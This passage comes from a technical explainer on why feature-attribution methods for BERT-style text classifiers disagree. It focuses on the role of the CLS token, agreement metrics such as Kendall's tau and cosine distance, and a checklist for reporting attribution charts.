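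Adding CLS to the total lowers each word's share in the same way. Suppose a word has 25% of the importance when the total covers only words. If CLS is then added with 60% of the new total, the words share the remaining 40%, and this word's share falls to 0.25 × 40% = 10%. A word that had 50% falls to 20%. The second word still has twice the share of the first, so the drop from 25% to 10% is not evidence that the method assigns the first word less importance.

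The study is only indirectly relevant to CLS, because neither of its classifiers has a CLS readout. The researchers also re-implemented six of the methods. For four of them, including AttCAT, they changed how the gradients are computed and did not test what difference this made.

Khasanova and Tetko (2026), in *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, offer a different explanation for the disagreement, which is that the models were not accurate enough. Tetko is an author of both studies. They first trained a model to detect functional groups, such as the hydroxyl group in alcohols, so the correct atoms were known. The model was nearly perfect, and the methods picked out the right atoms, though Grad-CAM's maps spread to neighbouring atoms. On mutations, the model's ROC-AUC was 0.85 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). They then flipped up to half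 of the training labels at random. Agreement between methods weakened as accuracy fell, and dropped more sharply at a ROC-AUC of around 0.65.

They measured agreement by cosine distance, which is 0 for two sets of scores with the same proportions. They dropped the initial special token for most methods, then rescaled each molecule's scores to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling makes unrelated scores look fairly similar, since two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine distance of only about 0.25.

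| Pair of methods | Functional groups | Mutations |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and "SHAP" | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Integrated gradients and occlusion | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.332 | 0.176 |

These averages cover molecules in the positive class. The near-zero distance in the first row is weak evidence that the two families agree, because "SHAP" here is GradientSHAP, which averages integrated gradients over noisy copies of the baseline. The comparison with occlusion is more informative because occlusion removes whole tokens and uses no gradients. It suggests that gradient methods and methods that remove tokens can agree closely about ordinary tokens when the model is accurate.

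Agreement between methods does not prove that their explanations are good. Integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and a related method, DeepLIFT, agreed closely at every noise level, even when half the labels were flipped, which leaves a two-class training set with no usable information about the classes.

Zafar and colleagues use two tests of this kind for text. In the first, the top tokens should be similar for two trained models that make the same predictions. In the second, they should differ between a trained model and one with random weights in its final layers. Sentence scores did better than token scores on both tests. When BERT classified IMDB reviews, the top 25% of sentences for the trained and partly randomised models did not overlap at all in almost half of the cases.

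Both charts would fail the second test for CLS, because random weights don't change either result. CLS still has the only bar when gradients are taken after the last layer, and its Shapley value is still zero when it is in every coalition.

### What disagreement between methods can show

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and colleagues, named this problem. Of the data scientists interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. The paper calls for measures to help practitioners tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

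In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) measured how often attribution methods conflict on five text datasets. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of tokens in two rankings and ranges from −1 (all pairs reversed) to 1 (all pairs in the same order). The average τ among LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP was 0.43 for an older recurrent network but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. Without ties, 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of pairs in the same order, barely more than chance.

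The two versions of SHAP also produced different rankings, so the label "SHAP" on a chart doesn't identify a single one. One version approximates Shapley values with integrated gradients and the other with DeepLIFT, and the average τ between them over both networks was 0.28.

Rankings can disagree about CLS even when they agree on everything else. Let two methods put $n$ words in the same order, with CLS first in one ranking and last in the other. There are $n(n+1)/2$ pairs, of which the $n$ pairs containing CLS are reversed, so

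$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2n}{n(n+1)/2} = 1 - \frac{4}{n+1}$$

The position of CLS can change τ by at most $4/(n+1)$ for a text of $n$ words. For the four words of "The acting is superb", τ falls from 1 to 0.2, but it falls only to 0.8 for 19 words and to 0.98 for 199. The position of CLS therefore cannot explain the low agreement on long reviews, such as the τ of 0.11 between LIME and integrated gradients for DistilBERT on IMDb.

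Including CLS can distort a comparison of the scores themselves more than it distorts τ. In the two charts for this sentence, the cosine distance between the word scores is about 0.01, taking the values described as almost nothing to be zero. Including CLS, which scores 2.1 in one chart and 0 in the other, raises the distance to 0.59. Adding many low-scoring words to the sentence would not reduce this effect as it does for τ.

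Low agreement does not show that either method is wrong. Neely and colleagues point out that several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, a few strongly positive or negative words may decide a review's class, while the order of the remaining words is arbitrary. They therefore recommend diagnostic tests instead of agreement scores. They also cite earlier results against both families. LIME and SHAP tend to rank a token that contributes nothing as the most relevant, and gradient methods can do no better than random when researchers remove the top features and retrain the model.

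The extended study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), reaches the same conclusion about rank correlation but gives different advice. It suggests trying several methods and asking people whether the explanations match their intuition for the task. That may be practical for content moderators who need to see why a model flagged a post. For CLS, this approach would tend to favour whichever chart leaves the token out.

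*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains the model so that its explanations agree, which lets the developer adjust how much they disagree. Training can change the words' scores, but it cannot remove the zeros that follow from the readout or the choice of players.

### What a report of attributions must state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and gives a short example for a credit-risk model. The example lists the target (the probability of default), the 14 features, a baseline of 1,000 reference samples and the calculation method. It also includes the result of a check against random weights and a warning that two features, income and debt-to-income ratio, are correlated.

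A chart with a CLS bar, or without one, needs some further details:

- Layer: the vectors that the scores refer to, since CLS can have the whole score after the last layer and a small share at the input.
- Side of LayerNorm: whether the score comes from before or after it, because a signed score can be almost zero on one side and large on the other.
- Reduction: whether each token has a signed score or a norm score, and whether the ranking ignores signs.
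- Baseline: what stands for the absence of each token, including CLS, and the model's output on that baseline.
- Players: which tokens the analyst could withhold, and what happened to the readout if CLS was among them.
- Normalisation: whether the analyst dropped special tokens before or after rescaling, and how much of the total they held.

For "The acting is superb", the gradient chart could be captioned "Signed gradient × activation for the positive logit, taken after the final LayerNorm of layer 11 of 12, with all tokens included and no rescaling." The SHAP chart could be captioned "Shapley values for the same logit, with the four words as players, mask tokens replacing absent words, CLS and SEP always present, and a base value of 0.5." A reader could then tell that the SHAP chart has no CLS bar because the calculation never varied CLS.
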